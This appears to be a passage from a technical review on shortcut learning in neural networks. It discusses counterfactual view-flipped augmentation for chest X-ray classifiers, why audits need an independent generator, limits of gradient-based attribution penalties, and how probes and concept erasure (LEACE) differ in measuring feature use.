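| Training data | Answers changed by flipping the view | AUC, real images | AUC, flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 59% | 70% | 53% |
| Rare combinations repeated | 47% | 73% | 58% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 66% | 71% | 53% |
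| View-flipped copies | 12% | 71% | 68% |

The 59% and the audit's 47% come from separate experiments, and the 59% varied widely between runs. Even so, only the view-flipped copies brought the rate of changed answers close to the 7% of a classifier trained without the strong correlation. The AUC figures support this, because the gap between real and flipped images shrank from 17 points to 3. They are a useful check because a classifier can also change few answers if it rarely predicts fluid, which only 12% of the training images showed.

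Accuracy on real images barely improved, though. It stayed at 71%, compared with 84% for the classifier trained without the strong correlation.

### Why the audit needs its own generator

Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator to make the training copies and another to audit the trained classifier. If they had used the same version for both, the classifier could have appeared robust because it had adapted to that version's edits.

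A hypothetical example shows how completely this could mislead. Suppose that PA images usually show fluid, AP images usually do not, and the generator leaves a faint trace in every image it makes. The edited copies reverse the link between view and fluid. A classifier can then fit nearly all the training data without detecting fluid, by predicting it for PA images without the trace and AP images with it. When the same generator flips the view of a test image, it also adds the trace, so the two effects cancel and the prediction stays the same. The audit would report perfect invariance. Testing the same classifier with a generator that left no trace would reveal its reliance on view, because nearly every prediction would change.

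The two versions in the study were only partly independent. Both adapted the same pretrained model, although the auditing version also retrained the part that encodes and decodes images. If they left similar traces, the classifier might have learned a rule of this kind, which would also explain why it seemed to ignore the view while its accuracy on real images stayed low. The published results do not show whether this happened. Comparing predictions on real PA and AP images from patients with the same diagnosis would be a useful further check because it does not need a generator.

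### Attribution penalties

Another way to teach invariance is to control the saliency map itself. An attribution penalty punishes a network for responding to parts of an image that experts have marked as irrelevant. A simple version is

$$\lambda\sum_{i \notin M}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the relevant region and $x_i$ is a pixel. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several methods that use such regions in training. The methods did improve accuracy under distribution shift, but there was no strong relation between how well a network's saliency maps matched the experts' regions and how well the network generalised. The weak link between saliency scores and Flip accuracy on Waterbirds fits this finding.

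Gradient penalties can fail to produce invariance partly because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, whereas invariance concerns a large one. Suppose a shortcut $s$ is +1 or −1 and the network's predicted probability is $\sigma(10s)$. At either value the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.0005, so a penalty on the gradient is close to zero. Yet switching the shortcut from +1 to −1 moves the probability from almost 1 to almost 0. Applying the penalty to the score before the logistic function prevents this failure, but the score itself can also be flat at both values and change sharply between them.

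The other problem is that some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. A mask can separate a watermark from a bird, but the view of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the lungs. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a position in the image. An edit that changes the view can test for this kind of shortcut, but a map of important pixels cannot.

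### Information present and information used

Some researchers test for invariance by checking whether a probe can recover the shortcut from the network's internal features, as Müller and Berens did with line thickness. The probe measures whether the information is present, not whether the network uses it. For example, if the internal features are a core value $c$ and a shortcut value $s$, and the final layer computes $w_c c + w_s s$ with $w_s = 0$, a probe can read $s$ perfectly even though changing $s$ has no effect on the output.

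Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a probe of those layers would recover the shortcuts exactly as well after DFR as before. Yet Ravuru and Srivastava found that the effect of removing the shortcuts fell by 62%.

A probe can predict the shortcut even when the network has encoded only the label, if the two are correlated. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy from a network that represented only the type of bird. Researchers should therefore train and test probes on data where the label and the shortcut are independent.

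Erasing information about a shortcut is a stronger remedy than reducing the network's use of it, but it can also destroy core features. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, which projects out the directions a linear probe could use to recover a concept. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. On film reviews, erasing the directions for the sentiment words lowered accuracy from 92% to 72%, although removing the words themselves had hardly changed the predictions. Those directions evidently contained much of the network's general information about sentiment.

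Much of LEACE's apparent gain for RoBERTa on HANS came from the network predicting entailment less often. Accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on pairs where the second sentence shares words with the first but does not follow from it. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, accuracy fell from above 97% to 59%.
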